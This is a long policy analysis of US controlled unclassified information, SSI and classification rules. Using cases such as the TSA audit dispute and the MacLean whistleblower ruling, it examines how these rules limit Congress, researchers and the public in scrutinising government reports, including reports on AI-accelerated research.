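The Pentagon's argument has some basis, because software that can read 25 reports in minutes makes it easier to trace a weakness from year to year. But a foreign intelligence service that wanted these reports has had up to a quarter of a century to copy them, so withdrawing them now hides little from it. The people most likely to lose access are Americans who never saved a copy. The argument is stronger for future reports, but it is as open-ended as the FAA's 1997 case for a broad SSI category, and an official could apply it to nearly every statistic about AI research.

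The removal was also incomplete. POGO found that the office had taken down the links to the reports, but many of the files were still on the website on 17 August and could be opened by anyone who knew the address or found them through a search engine. POGO put its own collection online. It also argued that the removal appeared to break both the requirement for a version free of controls and another statute that requires the Pentagon to post its mandatory reports to Congress on a public website. The first requirement concerns what the director sends to Congress, so POGO's case for public access depends mostly on the second.

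Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross asked the defence secretary for an explanation by 26 August, according to Defense News. Warren also accused Henninger of breaking a promise, made at her 2025 nomination hearing, to inform the public "to the maximum extent possible" about problems with weapons. The testing office had shrunk from 126 staff to 30, and in June GAO warned that the Pentagon's drive to field new weapons would outpace the office's ability to catch problems. With fewer testers inside the Pentagon, outside readers matter more, because some may notice problems that the remaining staff miss.

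### What GAO can publish

GAO belongs to the legislative branch, so the agencies it examines have no authority over its conclusions, but they have considerable influence over what it can publish. GAO's *Restricted Reports* lists products it has not posted because the audited agencies determined that the products contain classified information or CUI. Classified products have numbers ending in C, and those with CUI have numbers ending in SU.

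A copy of GAO's list from early 2023 contains 25 restricted products for fiscal year 2022, of which 20 have the CUI suffix and 5 have the classified one. Free Government Information noted that the list omits products with classified titles and reports on a single intelligence agency, so the true share of classified products is probably higher. The CUI products covered subjects well beyond defence, including tax administration and, a few weeks into fiscal year 2023, how long the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission takes to process complaints. One of the 20 was a February 2022 report on the Pentagon's AI strategies, its inventory of AI projects and its guidance on collaboration.

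GAO publishes an open version of many of its restricted reports. Members of Congress and their staff can see from the titles on GAO's list that a restricted report exists, and can ask its congressional relations office for a copy. GAO quietly began publishing the list only in October 2015, as the Federation of American Scientists reported at the time.

Agencies can also influence the text before GAO publishes it. In November 2023 a group of senators wrote to the Education Department about a GAO report on fraud risks in student-loan relief (Vote Smart reproduces the letter). The department had reviewed the version intended for the public and marked whole sentences and one whole footnote as CUI, and GAO changed the report to meet its concerns. The senators' staff read the unamended version and could not find a reasonable justification for the markings. According to the senators, the department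 had also tried to mark material for another draft as CUI, including information it had already made public.

The senators suspected that the department wanted to hide embarrassing findings. Their letter gives only one side, and a report on fraud risks could well describe weaknesses that a fraudster would exploit. But that cannot justify marking information that was already public. The case also shows that readers may never notice how a marking has changed a report, because GAO can reword or drop a sentence instead of visibly redacting it.

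In 2026, Pentagon officials blocked the public release of GAO's entire annual report on the F-35 by labelling it CUI, according to The Straits Times. Congress requires that report, and GAO had published its assessments of the aircraft for more than 20 years. Members of Congress could still get the findings, as with the testing office's CUI edition, but the agency being audited had decided whether the public could read them.

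### A dispute over an airport audit

SSI restricts auditors more firmly than CUI does, because it has a statute behind it. John Roth, then inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, found this out when his office examined computer security at John F. Kennedy airport in New York. TSA, one of the agencies he was auditing, marked several passages of his draft as SSI. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Security Controls for DHS Information Systems at John F. Kennedy* (2015) includes his account of what followed:

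- **22 July 2014:** Roth's office sends the department a draft and asks for comments within 30 days.
- **20 October:** The department passes on TSA's markings, almost two months after the original deadline.
- **19 November:** Roth formally challenges the markings in a memo to John Pistole, the head of TSA.
- **16 December:** Roth has received no reply and writes again.
- **13 January 2015:** The head of the SSI Office, which made the markings, upholds them.

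Roth had a strong case on most of the passages. His office had used the same or similar wording in published audits of the Dallas and Atlanta airports, and the department had cleared both. The SSI Office had marked the tables of software weaknesses in the sections on TSA and the customs agency, but not the equivalent table in the section on immigration enforcement. Roth also argued that the weaknesses were common to nearly all computer systems and that his descriptions were too general to help an attacker.

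TSA had a better argument about a photograph of one of its equipment cabinets. The cabinet stood in a corridor that the public could reach through unsecured doors, so someone who recognised the corridor could have found the cabinet. Roth replied that the report did not give the cabinet's location and that TSA could remove the risk by securing the corridor.

The inspector general thought TSA was wrong, but he could not publish the passages. He explained in the DHS Office of Inspector General's *IG Protests TSA's Edits of Audit Report* (2015) that the law bars a public report from including material TSA has labelled SSI. He put a redacted version online, with his objections attached, for airline passengers, computer-security specialists and the rest of the public. The congressional committees that oversee the department received unredacted copies from him nearly six months after the draft.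 He also asked TSA's new acting head to overrule the SSI Office.

In the disputes that the House committee described in its 2014 report, senior officials overrode the SSI Office's specialists, but at Kennedy airport the office itself insisted on the markings. Moving decisions from political appointees to specialists would therefore not have been enough to help Roth, who needed someone outside TSA with the power to decide.

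The same thing happened in 2016. Roth's office sent TSA a draft that summarised its earlier airport audits, and TSA marked as SSI six pieces of information that those audits had already disclosed, according to MeriTalk. Readers could have found the missing text on his office's own website. Roth wrote to the head of TSA that the agency "cannot be trusted to administer the program in a reasonable manner", a passage that POGO's *TSA Found to be Abusing Pseudo-Classification System (Again)* reprints. In later testimony, the DHS Office of Inspector General traced the problem to about a decade before the House report, when GAO found that TSA lacked the internal controls to be reasonably sure that its staff were applying SSI properly.

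### Access for staff with a clearance

Congressional aides without a clearance gain most from controls short of classification. They cannot obtain GAO's classified products, according to Roll Call's *GAO Releases List of Restricted Reports* (2015), but they can ask for a GAO report with the CUI suffix.

An aide with a clearance can have less access to FED ONLY reports than to Secret ones. A Secret marking does not by itself exclude people who work for the legislative branch, whereas an aide has no way to qualify for FED ONLY material. Read literally, the rules would let a cleared aide see a Secret report on a weapon but bar the same aide from a less sensitive FED ONLY report on it.

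| Restriction | Can a committee aide read the document? | Who else could the aide show it to? |
|---|---|---|
| CUI with no further limit | Yes, for official work | Anyone with a lawful government purpose |
| CUI marked FED ONLY | Not by definition, though officials have said that this was never the intention | Executive-branch employees and armed forces personnel |
| Secret | Yes, with a clearance and a need to know | Other people with a clearance and a need to know |

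The table follows the rules as agencies write them, but some of them may not bind Congress. POGO maintains that CUI rules apply only within the agency, a point it made about TSA's threats against Jason Chaffetz, the congressman whom the department accused of disclosing SSI. If POGO is right, a committee that shows a CUI report to an outside specialist may not break any rule. The committee would still have a practical reason to hold back, because agency officials who feel betrayed can be slower to send the next document.

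A Republican congressional aide also found classification more predictable, telling Air Force Times in 2023 that the rules for "secret" and above were "very cut and dried", while CUI had "no rhyme or reason". One unnamed aide is weak evidence, but the inspector general's findings about contradictory training support the complaint. When an agency refuses to hand over a classified report, a committee can at least ask which requirement its staff fail to meet, whereas an official who withholds a FEDCON report may not know whether the limit applies to Congress at all.

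GAO withholds reports with the CUI suffix from its website, as it does classified reports, even though the agencies that marked them CUI never had to describe any harm that publication would cause.

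## What researchers and the public can obtain

Congress and its auditors can press an agency for a document, but most outsiders lack that power. Someone without a clearance can ask the agency to share a CUI document under the CUI rule or, like any member of the public, request it under FOIA.

An economist at a state university who studies how AI changes research might hear that an agency has a report on what share of the leading companies' research is now done by AI systems. The report is marked as controlled unclassified information (CUI), so her lack of a security clearance doesn't bar her from reading it.

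### Persuading the agency to share it

A researcher at a state university needs a lawful government purpose to obtain the report. If the agency has asked her to check the report's methods, she has one. If she wants the report for her own article, her position is much weaker. She could argue that state law set up her university to do research. The agency could answer that the only example the Code of Federal Regulations gives of an outside function is law enforcement, which is rather different from research. A freelance journalist could hardly make her argument.

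The agency decides whether to share a report, and an outside researcher can't use the controlled unclassified information (CUI) rule to force it to, because the rule encourages sharing but creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government. In practice, she needs an official who wants her to read the report. An agency that doubts its own figures has little reason to send them to a known critic, so the outsiders who get access this way will tend to be the ones the agency already trusts.

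A limit such as FED ONLY can keep a researcher from obtaining a document even if an official is willing to share it. The Pentagon's Ukraine-aid documents suggest that such limits may be common.

If the researcher overcomes these obstacles, the agency will normally want a written agreement. The CUI rule binds people outside the executive branch only through such agreements. If an agency can't arrange one but its mission requires sharing the document, it need only tell the recipient that the government "strongly encourages" them to protect it.

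### Keeping the file

A paper copy is easy to handle. The agency can send it by ordinary post, and the economist can keep it in a locked drawer in a room where others can't read it or overhear her discussing it. The difficulty starts when she types up her notes. The rule treats paraphrasing as re-use of the information, so notes that restate the report's restricted figures are also CUI, as is the draft article she builds from them.

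An agency that sets security requirements for her computer must normally base them on NIST SP 800-171, a National Institute of Standards and Technology standard for protecting CUI on systems outside the government. The version in current Pentagon contracts has 110 requirements, and even rich universities have struggled to meet it. In *Cybersecurity Implementation and Updates from the University Perspective* (Burns, Hochstetler and DiPalma, 2025), research officials from three universities described their progress. Johns Hopkins had a central environment that met the standard from May 2025, but the systems run by its schools and departments still did not. The University of Pittsburgh decided in 2022 to approve projects involving CUI, but in 2024 it barred CUI from its systems until it had built its own central environment.

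Pittsburgh expected to spend $3,287,000 over five years. The government's own estimates for a large organisation add up to a similar amount, about $2,979,000, over the same period. Greenberg Traurig's *FAR Controlled Unclassified Information Rule Standardizes and Extends Cybersecurity Requirements* reports these estimates from a January 2025 proposal by the FAR Council, which writes federal purchasing rules.

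| Organisation | First year | Each later year |
|---|---|---|
| University of Pittsburgh, including Pentagon certification | $798,185 | about $622,000 on average |
| Larger contractor, government estimate | $683,400 | $574,000 |
| Small business, government estimate | $175,700 | $103,800 |

Pittsburgh's first-year figure includes $320,185 for certification, which matters to a university that wants Pentagon contracts but not to an economist who wants to read one civilian report. The other $478,000 is for the environment itself. That is a small sum compared with research spending of $1.2 billion a year, and a university with many defence projects can spread it across them. A small college, think tank or newspaper usually can't, and would be paying for the whole system to read a handful of documents.

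The rules are also changing. In July 2026 the Pentagon suspended its plan to require contractors who handle CUI to be certified by an outside assessor from November, and set up a task force on the program's cost and burden (Cummings, *EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC Program Review*, 2026). By late October the task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps (Federal News Network, *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC*, 2026). But the suspension removed only the outside assessment, and contractors must still meet the 110 requirements and assess themselves (Holland & Knight, *DOW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements*, 2026). Some universities have paid settlements over claims that they fell short.

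The burden may grow for civilian agencies' contractors. Mondaq's *FAR Council Proposes Revised CUI Safeguarding And Incident-Reporting Framework* (2026) describes a 23 June proposal that would extend a newer version of the standard to them. They would have to report incidents within 72 hours and pass the same duties on to subcontractors.

One part of that proposal could spread restrictions beyond the documents that agencies mark. EDUCAUSE (2026), the association for university information technology, asked the council to define what counts as "clear evidence" that a document is probably CUI with a missing or wrong marking. It also asked the council to state that universities need not infer that a document is CUI or mark it themselves. Without such a limit, a university's lawyers might well tell researchers to treat anything doubtful as CUI.

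### Comparison with a clearance

A clearance costs the economist very little, because the government pays for the background investigation. The price ranges from a few hundred dollars for a Secret clearance to several thousand for Top Secret. But an agency or a cleared contractor has to sponsor her, and the process commonly takes months. Foreign colleagues would seldom qualify, because the government generally reserves clearances for US citizens.

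The several thousand dollars for a clearance and the $478,000 for Pittsburgh's environment aren't directly comparable, because the clearance covers one person and the environment serves a whole university. A clearance also doesn't let a researcher take a Secret report back to campus. The university would need its own security approval and approved storage, which few universities would take on for one report. A CUI document is therefore easier to keep on campus than a Secret one.

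The difference between access to Secret and CUI reports narrows if an outside economist is willing to travel. An agency could show a Secret report to a cleared economist in its own offices, or let an uncleared one read a CUI report there on a government computer, and the economist's university would need no special system. An agency that wanted outside criticism of its AI measurements could do this quite cheaply.

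### Permission to publish

Suppose the economist reads the report and finds that its main estimate rests on a survey that only three companies answered. She still can't print the restricted figures, because disclosing CUI without a lawful government purpose counts as unauthorised under the rule. Her critique therefore depends on whether the agency she is criticising agrees to release the information or lift the control.

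If a scholar who has read a controlled report later uses public data to reach an estimate similar to the report's, the agency may suspect that she took it from there, and she will have trouble proving otherwise. Some scholars would sensibly decline to read the report for this reason. Cleared researchers have the same problem, usually under stricter nondisclosure terms.

Agencies gain something from readers who can't publish. The economist could point out the weakness in the survey, and the agency could fix it before a minister or legislator relied on the estimate. But nobody outside would know whether the agency had acted on the criticism.

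### The policy on fundamental research

For four decades, the government has had a policy against restricting unclassified university research. In 1982 a National Academy of Sciences panel chaired by Dale Corson of Cornell examined whether the Soviet Union was gaining from open American science. The panel thought that most university research should be fully open and some should be classified, with limited restrictions short of classification for a small "gray area" in between.

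President Reagan's National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), issued in September 1985, cited the Corson panel but left out the grey area. It covers fundamental research, meaning basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely, as opposed to proprietary work and industrial development. Under the directive, the products of fundamental research should stay unrestricted as far as possible, and classification is the means of control where national security requires it for federally funded work. The directive adds that "no restrictions may be placed upon the conduct or reporting" of unclassified fundamental research, except as US statutes provide.

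The reasoning is that a government which wants secrecy should have to meet the demanding test for it, and should otherwise leave scientists alone. Condoleezza Rice, then national security adviser, reaffirmed the policy in 2001. Ashton Carter did so for the Pentagon in 2010 and put it more bluntly, calling classification "the only appropriate mechanism". (The National Academies have since attributed that sentence to the directive itself.)

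NSDD-189 tried to keep fundamental research free of controls short of classification, but controlled unclassified information (CUI) is now such a control. The National Academies write that CUI "has blurred the lines for fundamental research". NSDD-189 leaves room for it by making an exception for restrictions set by statute, since many CUI categories are based on statutes.

JASON, an independent group of scientists that advises the government, addressed the conflict in *Fundamental Research Security* (2019), after the National Science Foundation asked it whether some areas of research needed more control. JASON thought universities could handle controlled unclassified information (CUI) protections for things like medical and student records. But it advised the foundation to discourage the use of new CUI definitions to put "intermediate-level boundaries" around areas of fundamental research.

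The objection was partly to vagueness. The registry had 125 categories by then, and the official description of "Export Controlled Research" was little more than a dictionary definition of research. JASON preferred strict controls on narrow areas, by which it meant classification.

JASON softened its advice somewhat in *Safeguarding the Research Enterprise* (2024), accepting that CUI controls may suit a few highly sensitive projects, though it calls CUI "a rather blunt and ineffective tool" for research security in general. The possible controls it lists for such projects include official approval before a scientist publishes a paper, speaks at a conference or posts data or software. If a grant recipient accepts any of these requirements, the project loses its status as fundamental research, and with it the freedom to share results with foreign students and colleagues. Some universities had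 said they would refuse money on those terms.

The 2024 report also explains why early openness can serve security. Physicists once hoped to build invisibility cloaks from specially structured materials. Large cloaks proved unworkable, but the computational and patterning methods behind them helped engineers design antennas for 5G phones. If the government had restricted the work at the start, fewer outsiders could have discovered that large cloaks were unworkable or that the methods had another use. JASON therefore wanted officials to judge projects individually and to consider controls mainly as a technology matures. It noted that under the Department of Energy's system, some projects face or avoid extra controls depending on whether the applicant describes them as AI or as robotics.

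It is hard to establish how often grants now include CUI clauses. JASON's 2019 study mentions cases of publication and access limits in grants and cooperative agreements but doesn't count them. The more recent comments from university groups concern contracts. In *FAR Case 2017-016* (2025), for example, the higher-education associations ACE, AAU, APLU, COGR, and EDUCAUSE asked the FAR Council to replace a differently worded definition with the CUI rule's own. Their request suggests real worry about the reach of CUI, but it doesn't show whether grant officers have started adding CUI clauses to ordinary research.

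NSDD-189 would help our economist if she measured AI's share of research herself, with a federal grant and public data. It would not give her access to the agency's report, because an agency's internal study is not university research. It also doesn't cover a company's own measurements, because the directive expressly excludes proprietary research.

### Requesting the report under FOIA

The economist's other option is to file a FOIA request. She does not need to give a reason, belong to a university or be a US citizen. A CUI marking is not itself a reason to withhold a document under FOIA, so she should receive the report unless an exemption covers it.

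A researcher who obtains a report through FOIA can publish it. The CUI rule doesn't require her to sign an agreement, so she is freer to use the report than a colleague whom the agency invited to read it. The agency can keep treating its own copy as CUI, so an official might still refuse to e-mail the report even after she has posted it on her website.

Much depends on what the report contains. FOIA's exemptions would divide it up roughly as follows:

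- **Figures that the companies supplied.** Exemption 4 protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), a newspaper wanted food-stamp sales figures for individual shops, and the Supreme Court dropped the old requirement to show substantial competitive harm. Information can now qualify if its owner customarily keeps it private, at least where the government has promised to do the same. An AI company could probably meet that test for unpublished measurements of its own research.
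- **Advice and drafts.** Exemption 5 covers internal deliberation before a decision, among other things. It would protect a passage recommending new rules for AI laboratories, though agencies generally have to separate out the facts and release them.
- **Information that another statute protects.** Exemption 3 applies here, and it is how SSI stays closed. No harm from the particular release need be shown if the statute itself requires secrecy.
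- **The agency's own overall estimate.** If this is final, factual and too general to expose any one company, it may well fall under no exemption at all.

The overall estimate is also what a legislator or voter would most want. If the agency had properly classified it, Exemption 1 would have kept it secret. The economist therefore does benefit from the lighter marking, though for reasons unrelated to clearances.

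Glen Milner, who lived near a naval base in Washington State, asked the Navy for data and maps showing how far the damage from an explosion there might reach. The Navy had not classified them, but it argued that releasing them would endanger the base. It relied on Exemption 2 of the Freedom of Information Act, which concerns an agency's internal personnel rules. In *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011), the Supreme Court ruled against the Navy, holding that the exemption covered matters such as hiring and pay, not data about explosions. The Court took the danger seriously but said the Navy had other ways to protect such information, including classification.

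Within a year of the victory, Congress limited its effect on explosives data by letting the Pentagon withhold unclassified information on the security of its critical infrastructure, including explosives safety. The Pentagon must first weigh the public interest in release. Congress could pass a similar statute for AI measurements. An agency can also respond to a request by classifying the document, if the document meets the normal test for classification and a senior official takes part.

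### How far judges defer

Under FOIA, a judge decides afresh whether an agency may withhold a record, even a classified one, and the agency has to justify withholding it. In practice, though, judges rarely feel able to overrule an intelligence officer on what a foreign government might learn from a record. Courts give substantial weight to an official's sworn account of how release would damage national security, and generally accept it if it is detailed and plausible.

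Courts are more willing to question a claim that a memo is deliberative, or that a company really keeps a figure private, than a claim that information is classified. Since 2016, agencies have also had to foresee that releasing a record would harm a protected interest before withholding it under most Freedom of Information Act exemptions, unless another law bars its release. An official who marked a report as controlled unclassified information (CUI) without describing any harm may therefore leave a government lawyer to find one later. But this happens only if somebody knows about the report, asks for it and can afford to sue.

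Requesters have much less room to challenge the withholding of Sensitive Security Information (SSI). A challenge to TSA's decision to designate information as SSI generally goes to a federal appeals court, which must accept the agency's factual findings if substantial evidence supports them. Although SSI is unclassified, a requester has little better chance of obtaining it than if it were classified Secret.

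### Which outsiders gain

Because these controls don't require a clearance, an agency can more easily consult specialists it already wants to hear from, particularly at universities that have paid for a compliant system. It can also more easily consult foreign researchers, who could seldom get a clearance, as long as it doesn't mark the material NOFORN and no export rule applies. Both groups can improve the agency's work on AI research acceleration, but they can't readily tell the public what they found.

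Journalists, campaigners and independent academics get little access to controlled unclassified information (CUI), because they usually have no recognised purpose for seeing it and no official willing to give them one. They do better under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), where an unclassified report is easier to obtain than a classified one if it is based on the government's own facts. If the report is based mainly on what AI companies disclosed in confidence, the copy they receive may be about as heavily redacted whether it was marked CUI or classified Secret.

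## Penalties and disclosure without permission

An outsider who can't get a document by asking may still learn its contents if an insider discloses it without permission. The case for intermediate controls assumes that insiders will do this more readily when the material isn't classified, because they risk less. They usually do risk less, mainly because they are less likely to go to prison, but they can lose their jobs under either system.

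### What each person risks

No single US statute makes every disclosure of classified information a crime, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Criminal Prohibitions on Leaks and Other Disclosures of Classified Defense Information* (2017). Prosecutors choose from several laws, depending on what someone disclosed, to whom and with what intent. Section 793 of the Espionage Act matters most here, and it carries up to ten years in prison.

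For SSI, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Consequences of unauthorized disclosure of SSI* (2004) provides for civil penalties, orders to retrieve the information or stop disclosing it, and discipline for federal employees. For CUI, the Code of Federal Regulations' *CUI Program Management* adds no penalties, but the law underlying a category may impose them. One such law, the Trade Secrets Act, makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose companies' confidential information without legal authority.

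| | Classified information | SSI | Ordinary CUI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal employee | Dismissal and loss of clearance; up to ten years in prison under 18 U.S.C. § 793 if the information relates to national defence | Discipline, including dismissal, and a civil penalty under 49 CFR 1520.17 | Discipline, which 32 CFR 2002.56 leaves to the agency; up to one year in prison under 18 U.S.C. § 1905 for a company's secrets |
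| Contractor | The same prison term under § 793; loss of clearance and probably of the job | A civil penalty or corrective order under 49 CFR 1520.17 | Whatever the contract and the category's own law provide |
| Journalist | § 793 applies to "whoever" passes on defence information, though prosecutors have rarely tested it against the press | No crime under the SSI rule; pressure to name the source | Nothing under the CUI rule, unless the journalist signed an agreement |

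The columns overlap because section 793, the U.S. Code's *Gathering, transmitting or losing defense information*, covers information "relating to the national defense" whether or not it is marked or classified. It applies to people who lawfully hold such information and wilfully pass it to someone not entitled to receive it, and to people who had no right to hold it. When they pass on information rather than a document, the section applies only if they have reason to believe that it could injure the United States or help a foreign nation.

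In *Gorin v. United States* (1941), the Supreme Court read "national defense" broadly enough to include "the related activities of national preparedness". A CUI report on how AI systems speed up weapons research could well qualify. A figure for the share of commercial AI research that machines now do seems much less likely to. The boundary isn't clear, however, and the Congressional Research Service found that courts tend to defer to the executive branch on where to draw it.

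The lack of a classification marking would still help a defendant. Prosecutors must show that the disclosure was at least potentially damaging to the United States or useful to a foreign government. In the case of John Kiriakou, a former CIA officer, the judge reasoned that someone with access to classified information can largely infer from its classification that disclosing it would be dangerous. A CUI marking does not support that inference, because an official can apply it without identifying any harm.

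Journalists face less danger in practice than the wording of section 793 suggests. As of March 2017, the government had never prosecuted a traditional news organisation for publishing classified information leaked to it. Journalists' sources are less safe. Samuel Morison, a naval intelligence analyst, went to prison in the 1980s for giving classified photographs to *Jane's Defence Weekly*. By 2017, prosecutions for leaks to the press appeared to be increasing.

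A lighter maximum penalty encourages disclosure more when officials would otherwise prosecute often. Suppose, for illustration, that an employee whom the agency identifies as a leaker loses the equivalent of five years' income, and that a prison sentence would add the equivalent of another 20. Classification then raises the expected loss from five years' income to six if one identified leaker in 20 goes to prison, and to 15 if one in two does. Where prosecution is rare, most of the deterrent comes from losing a career, which a lighter marking doesn't prevent.

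### Robert MacLean's disclosure

The SSI case of Robert MacLean shows what an employee can lose even when there is no risk of prison. MacLean became a federal air marshal in 2001, protecting passenger flights from hijackers. The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015) describes what happened next.

On 26 July 2003, the Department of Homeland Security issued a confidential warning that al-Qaeda planned to hijack passenger aircraft and that at least one attack could come by the end of the summer. TSA called in all its air marshals for briefings. A few days later, it sent MacLean a text message cancelling every overnight mission from Las Vegas, where he was based, until early August.

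MacLean thought the cancellations were dangerous. He also thought they were illegal, because federal law required marshals on flights that presented high security risks and gave priority to long non-stop ones. He asked a supervisor why, and the supervisor said TSA had no money left for hotels. He then called the office of the department's inspector general, where a special agent told him nothing could be done.

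MacLean told a reporter at the news network MSNBC, which published a story that marshals would no longer cover cross-country or international flights. Several members of Congress objected, and TSA put the marshals back on those flights within 24 hours.

The disclosure led TSA to correct a decision that two official channels had left alone. But anyone planning a hijacking could have learned from the story which flights had no marshals, and MacLean could not have known that TSA would reverse the decision so quickly.

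TSA did not identify him as the source at the time. In September 2004, he appeared in disguise on NBC's evening news to criticise the marshals' dress code, which he thought made them easy to spot. Colleagues recognised his voice, and he admitted the 2003 disclosure during the investigation that followed. TSA dismissed him in April 2006 for disclosing SSI without authorisation.

TSA had sent the text message unencrypted and without an SSI marking. It issued an order designating the message as SSI on 31 August 2006, more than four months after MacLean's dismissal, according to the Merit Systems Protection Board's *MacLean v. Department of Homeland Security* (2010). A federal appeals court rejected his challenge to that order in 2008. According to the Project On Government Oversight's *House Report Faults TSA Security Marking in Air Marshal Case*, TSA maintained that he must have understood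 how sensitive the message was without a label.

That argument has some force, since the regulation already covered specific details of air marshals' deployments, and MacLean did not dispute before the Supreme Court that the regulation barred his disclosure. But employees still have to guess what the regulation covers, and the House committee found that TSA itself had publicised marshals' presence on some flights.

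### What the Supreme Court decided

Federal law forbids agencies from punishing employees for disclosing what they reasonably believe is evidence of a violation of law, gross mismanagement, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, among other things. An employee who discloses information to the press loses this protection if the disclosure is "specifically prohibited by law", or if an executive order specifically requires the information to be kept secret in the interest of national defence or foreign affairs.

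The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, held that the first exception applied to MacLean. The Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit disagreed in 2013, and the Supreme Court upheld that decision 7–2 in January 2015.

The government first argued that TSA's regulation counted as "law". Chief Justice John Roberts answered that Congress had written "law, rule, or regulation" elsewhere in the same sentence, so it presumably meant something narrower by "law" alone. He added that an agency could otherwise escape the whistleblower statute by issuing a regulation against whistleblowing.

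The government also argued that Congress itself had prohibited the disclosure, because the SSI statute orders TSA to write secrecy rules. Roberts replied that the statute gave TSA the power to create a prohibition and considerable discretion over what to cover. The government said a marshal could lawfully have revealed that marshals would be absent from important flights as long as he did not say which ones, but the statute does not make that distinction.

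Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Anthony Kennedy, agreed that a regulation is not "law" in this sense but thought the SSI statute was itself a prohibition. Congress had said that TSA "shall" prohibit harmful disclosures, and agencies always have to work out which documents a secrecy law covers. She also said the ruling might offer little protection in future, because she read the majority opinion to mean that Congress could probably reverse the result by adding "and such disclosures are prohibited" to the statute.

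Under the decision, the SSI statute can still defeat a FOIA request, because FOIA requires only that a statute exempt the information from release, but it does not remove an employee's protection. In some circumstances, an air marshal could not lawfully be punished for giving a newspaper a document that the newspaper might have no right to obtain.

### How classification would have changed the case

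If TSA had properly classified the flight cancellations, MacLean would have fallen under the second exception. Classification rests on an executive order that requires secrecy for national security, so this statute does not protect an employee from being fired for giving classified information to a reporter, even if the information reveals a crime. MacLean could still have taken it to the inspector general, whom he had already tried, or to the Office of Special Counsel, which investigates reprisals against federal staff. The statute separately protects disclosures to those offices.

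This is the best evidence for the claim that intermediate controls leave more room for disclosure. It also seems to apply to ordinary CUI, because the CUI rule does not change whistleblower protections, even though the programme rests on an executive order.

The protection depends on the law behind each category of CUI. Some statutes, such as the one on tax returns, prohibit disclosure directly. If AI companies gave an agency confidential figures on their research, the Trade Secrets Act might have the same effect, though lawyers could dispute whether such a broad statute prohibits anything "specifically". An agency's own estimate, based on public data, would be safer to disclose than the companies' figures.

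The President could also remove the protection for whistleblowers without Congress. At the Supreme Court hearing, the government suggested that he could copy TSA's entire SSI regulation into an executive order, and Roberts wrote that this would "undoubtedly" create an exception to that protection. An executive order that required secrecy for measurements of AI research, in the interest of national defence, could likewise remove protection for people who disclose them, even if the measurements stayed unclassified.

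Congress excluded employees of the FBI, the CIA, the National Security Agency and several other intelligence bodies from the statute's protection, so an analyst at one of them who studied AI research acceleration could not rely on the MacLean ruling.

Protection also depends on what the official discloses. The cancelled flights were evidence of a specific danger and, MacLean believed, a breach of law. A report that AI systems now do 40% of a company's research may be important to legislators without being evidence of either. An official who leaked it could lawfully lose her job, however the report was marked. She would have a better case if she disclosed that her agency had hidden a serious safety failure.

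### The years after the dismissal

The legal protection came slowly. The Merit Systems Protection Board twice refused to reinstate MacLean, and by 2013 he faced bankruptcy, the Center for Public Integrity reported. The Supreme Court's ruling let him return to the board to argue that his disclosure met the statute's other conditions, but it did not give him his job back. The department reinstated him in May 2015, nine years after dismissing him.

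TSA then assigned him to covert flights again, although his face had been widely shown in the news. His lawyers would have preferred a ground job that did not depend on anonymity, according to Government Technology, but officials said the courts had told them to return him to his old post.

TSA dismissed him a second time in March 2019. According to Government Executive's *TSA Air Marshal Whistleblower Fired for Second Time* (2019), the agency accused him of posting crude and sexual comments about colleagues on an online forum for air marshals, viewing a pornographic website while driving on duty, and lying about how he copied a visitors' log. He denied the charge about the website and called the dismissal retaliation. TSA said it did not retaliate against employees.

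In February 2023, an administrative judge rejected MacLean's appeal of his second dismissal, so it has not been proven to be retaliation. His request for the full board to review that decision was still pending in November 2024, according to the Merit Systems Protection Board's *Case Report for November 15, 2024* (2024). The board had too few members to decide such cases when TSA dismissed him, and MacLean suspected that TSA had timed the dismissal for that reason.

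MacLean's disclosure changed policy within a day, but his colleagues could see that he needed almost nine years to win the legal point. An employee with a mortgage may reasonably care more about those years than about the difference between a civil penalty and prison. One case cannot establish how often whistleblowers lose their careers, and MacLean's was unusual in reaching the Supreme Court.

### Penalties for institutions

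Universities and companies that hold CUI for the government face penalties of their own. An agency can end a contract or bar a contractor from new ones. The government can also sue under the False Claims Act and recover three times its losses, plus a penalty for each false claim. The legal theory is that an organisation submits a false claim when it bills the government while falsely claiming to meet the contract's security requirements, even if nothing was leaked or stolen.

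Pennsylvania State University agreed in October 2024 to pay $1.25 million to settle Justice Department allegations that it had failed to meet cybersecurity requirements in 15 contracts or subcontracts involving the Pentagon or NASA between 2018 and 2023. Matthew Decker, the former chief information officer of its Applied Research Laboratory, brought the case and received $250,000.

In September 2025, the Georgia Tech Research Corporation, which handles research contracts for the Georgia Institute of Technology, agreed to pay $875,000. The government alleged that a laboratory doing cyber-defence research for the Pentagon lacked required antivirus software, and that Georgia Tech had reported a security score that did not describe any real system holding the data. Georgia Tech had argued that the case did not involve confidential information and that the government had told it the research needed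 no cybersecurity restrictions. Both institutions settled without a court finding them liable.

The Penn State payment is well under half of the $3.3 million that the University of Pittsburgh expected to spend over five years on meeting the requirements. Breaking the rules can still be worse for a university than complying, because a settlement doesn't include legal fees or damage to its reputation, and a university that depends on defence research has far more to lose if agencies stop awarding it contracts.

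The penalties probably affect outside scrutiny mainly by changing how institutions treat documents whose status is unclear. The settlements give university lawyers another reason for caution, and some may advise researchers to refuse CUI altogether. Fewer people would then read and discuss the material, even though no individual researcher faces prison.

The False Claims Act also rewards whistleblowers who report that information is protected too loosely, but an employee who reports that an agency has restricted a harmless document can expect no comparable reward. Decker received 20% of the Penn State settlement for reporting the university's lax protection of information.

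### Employees of AI companies

Most people who know how fast AI is speeding up AI research are company employees, and government markings usually don't bind them. Their contracts and trade secret law keep them quiet.

A confidentiality agreement can cover almost anything an employee learns at work, and the company can dismiss or sue someone who breaks it. Until 2024, OpenAI also asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. It dropped those terms after the news site Vox reported on them.

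Trade secret law adds court orders and damages. Stealing a trade secret is also a federal crime punishable by up to ten years in prison, the same maximum as under section 793 of the Espionage Act. Prosecutors must prove that the defendant intended an economic benefit to someone other than the owner, which would be difficult if the defendant were an engineer who only wanted to warn the public. A civil claim doesn't require proof of that intent.

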